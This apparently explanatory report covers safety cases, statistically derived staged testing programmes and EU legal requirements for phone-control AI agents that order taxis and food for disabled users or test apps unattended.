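A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For an agent that orders taxis and food, the main claim might be that it makes at most one wrong payment in 10,000 payment tasks, and that no wrong payment exceeds $50. The developer would then support each part:

- The agent can pay only through the guard. The evidence is a review of its permissions and the tests in which the guard crashed.
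- The agent proposes a wrong payment in at most 1% of tasks, as shown by the 368 ordinary runs.
- The guard lets through at most 1% of wrong payments, as shown by the 368 planted mistakes.
- The account can't go below zero. The evidence comes from the payment provider and from attempts to overspend.
- All the evidence concerns the current versions of the agent, the guard and the supported apps.

Writing the argument down makes its gaps easier to find. This one does not cover wrong messages, and it depends on how closely the test tasks match real errands. It also leaves out the user's approval, which adds some protection but is hard to rely on given the results of Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands.

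### A staged programme for personal use

No standard prescribes the sample sizes below. They are derived here from the zero-failure formula and assume independent cases.

| Stage | Sample | Pass criterion | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 368 different tasks that end in a committing action | The agent never proposes a wrong one | It does so in at most 1% of such tasks |
| Fault injection | 368 different planted mistakes | The guard stops all of them | It lets through at most 1% |
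| Varied phones and users | 59 set-ups that differ in phone, language, text size, access method and personal content | The user can always stop the agent and never gets stuck | At most 5% of set-ups have such a problem |
| Supervised trial | At least 12 people with motor impairments | Everyone can approve, reject and stop with their own access method | A problem that affects one user in five would have appeared with 93% probability |
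| Limited release | 2,995 committing actions under a low spending limit | None is wrong | At most 0.1% are wrong |

The supervised trial is too small to demonstrate safety, but it is meant to measure what a simulation can't, such as how long people take to stop the agent and how tiring they find the prompts. With the participants' agreement, the developer can also plant wrong orders on test accounts. If 12 people each see five wrong orders and the correlation between each person's responses is 0.5, the 60 prompts provide only as much information as 20 independent ones. Even if the participants rejected all 60, users might still miss up to 14% of wrong orders.

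It takes 898 runs in which no user gets stuck to show that users get stuck in at most one run in 300. At that rate, a user would need to call a carer about once a month. Thirty users would complete 898 runs in three days of limited release. But runs from only 30 people vary much less than 898 independent runs would, so it makes sense to continue the limited release for several weeks.

The developer also has to count attempts, since ten complaints mean little without knowing how many errands the agent attempted. Pan and colleagues analyzed self-driving tests in California and found that exits from autonomous mode came in clusters. Waymo's rate seemed to fall slightly over two years, but once they allowed for the clustering, the decline was indistinguishable from chance. An agent's failures may cluster in the same way after an app changes its layout.

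Errands without committing actions, such as playing music or looking up a bus, could go into limited release after the supervised trial, while the developer is still collecting evidence on payments. This would give users some benefit before the whole programme is finished.

### A staged programme for unattended testing

For app testing, the developer needs evidence on false alarms and on missed defects. The sample sizes are again derived here.

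| Stage | Sample | Pass criterion | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation on a working app | 2,995 different tests | No false alarms | A false-alarm rate of at most 0.1% |
| Simulation on broken copies | 59 different defects, or 299 for payments, logins and data deletion | The agent reports all of them | It misses at most 5%, or 1% |
| Varied devices | Every phone model and system version in the test fleet | Verdicts don't depend on the device | No consistent problem with any device in the fleet |
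| Shadow runs beside existing tests | Until people have confirmed 29 different real defects | The agent has reported all of them | It misses at most 10% of defects like these |
| Limited release | One low-risk feature | The agent may raise alarms but can't approve a release | How much work its alarms cause |

Few teams have 2,995 different tests. A team with 1,000 could run them all on three nights. If repeat runs of the same test have a correlation of 0.75, the 3,000 runs give about as much information as 1,200 independent tests. With no false alarms, this shows a false-alarm rate of at most 0.25%, or two to three a night, which many teams could accept.

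The defects also have to be different from one another. GUITester's benchmark has 143 tasks but only 26 defects, so even with a perfect score, the true miss rate could be as high as about 11%. A team can get realistic defects by undoing its own old bug fixes one at a time.

During shadow runs, the existing tests still determine whether the app is fit for release, and somebody investigates every disagreement between them and the agent. A disagreement can reveal a mistake by the agent or a defect that the existing tests missed. This stage may take months because ten failed tests in one night often come from a single defect, which counts only once towards the 29.

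### Retesting after updates

Pan and colleagues advise retesting the affected parts whenever the model, prompt, tools or workflow change, because the earlier evidence may no longer hold. For a phone agent, a change to any supported app also calls for retesting. A developer who uses another company's model should use a fixed version of it where possible, so that it doesn't change without notice.

Detecting small changes from average scores takes many runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that finding a two-point difference between versions takes about nine runs of each, and finding a one-point difference takes about 36.

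An average can also rise while performance on some tasks falls. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training on 507 business tasks. The average rose by 4 to 15 points in all five areas, but the success rate fell on 126 tasks. Some of those drops were surely due to chance, but a higher average doesn't help a user whose regular errand stops working.

After an update to the agent, the developer should therefore repeat all the planted-mistake tests, run each saved errand several times, and release the new version to a few users first. Apps can update on people's phones at any time, so the developer needs test phones that run the errands daily on the newest app versions. If an errand fails there, the agent can stop offering it until someone finds the cause. A test team can likewise rerun the agent on its broken copies after an update, and keep the old model available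 in case the new one misses defects.

### What the law requires

None of the European laws most likely to apply sets a minimum success rate or a maximum error rate for phone-control agents.

The European Accessibility Act has applied since June 2025 to products and services including smartphones, their operating systems, online shops and consumer banking. Phones must offer ways to operate them that don't require fine motor control or hand strength. An assistant preloaded by the manufacturer is probably covered as part of the phone, but it is less clear whether the act covers an agent sold separately. The act concerns whether people can use a product, and sets no minimum success rate for automated tasks.

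EN 301 549, the European standard for accessible information technology, turns such requirements into testable criteria. Two in its 2021 edition matter here:

- Before a payment, a legal commitment or the deletion of stored data, software has to make the action reversible, check the input for errors, or let the user review and confirm it.
- Users generally have to be able to switch off or extend a time limit. One permitted solution gives them at least 20 seconds to extend it with a simple action.

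Twenty seconds is enough for a 12-second selection but may be too short for a second attempt if the first is missed. An agent could also meet both criteria and still propose the wrong taxi one time in ten.

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software can be a medical device if its manufacturer intends it to compensate for a disability. General-purpose software isn't a medical device, so the regulation probably doesn't cover an ordinary phone assistant, but it might cover a dedicated agent for people with paralysis. This could be difficult for a small developer, because Google Play's exemption requires an app whose main purpose is to support disabled people, and declaring that purpose may help to make the app a medical device. The regulation requires medical devices to have reliable and repeatable performance suited to their intended use, and protection against single faults. It leaves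 the manufacturer to decide and justify what level of risk is acceptable.

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a reliability threshold. Providers of high-risk systems will have to test them against measures and probabilistic thresholds that the providers choose in advance, state the systems' accuracy in the instructions, and enable people to oversee and stop the systems. These duties don't apply yet. Ordering taxis and testing apps aren't on the act's list of high-risk uses, but under the act as adopted in 2024, an agent could still count as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs approval from an outside body.

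For unattended testing, the accessibility and medical-device rules apply to the app the company sells, not to the agent that tested it. A company that releases a banking app with an inaccessible payment screen is responsible for it even if every nightly test passed.
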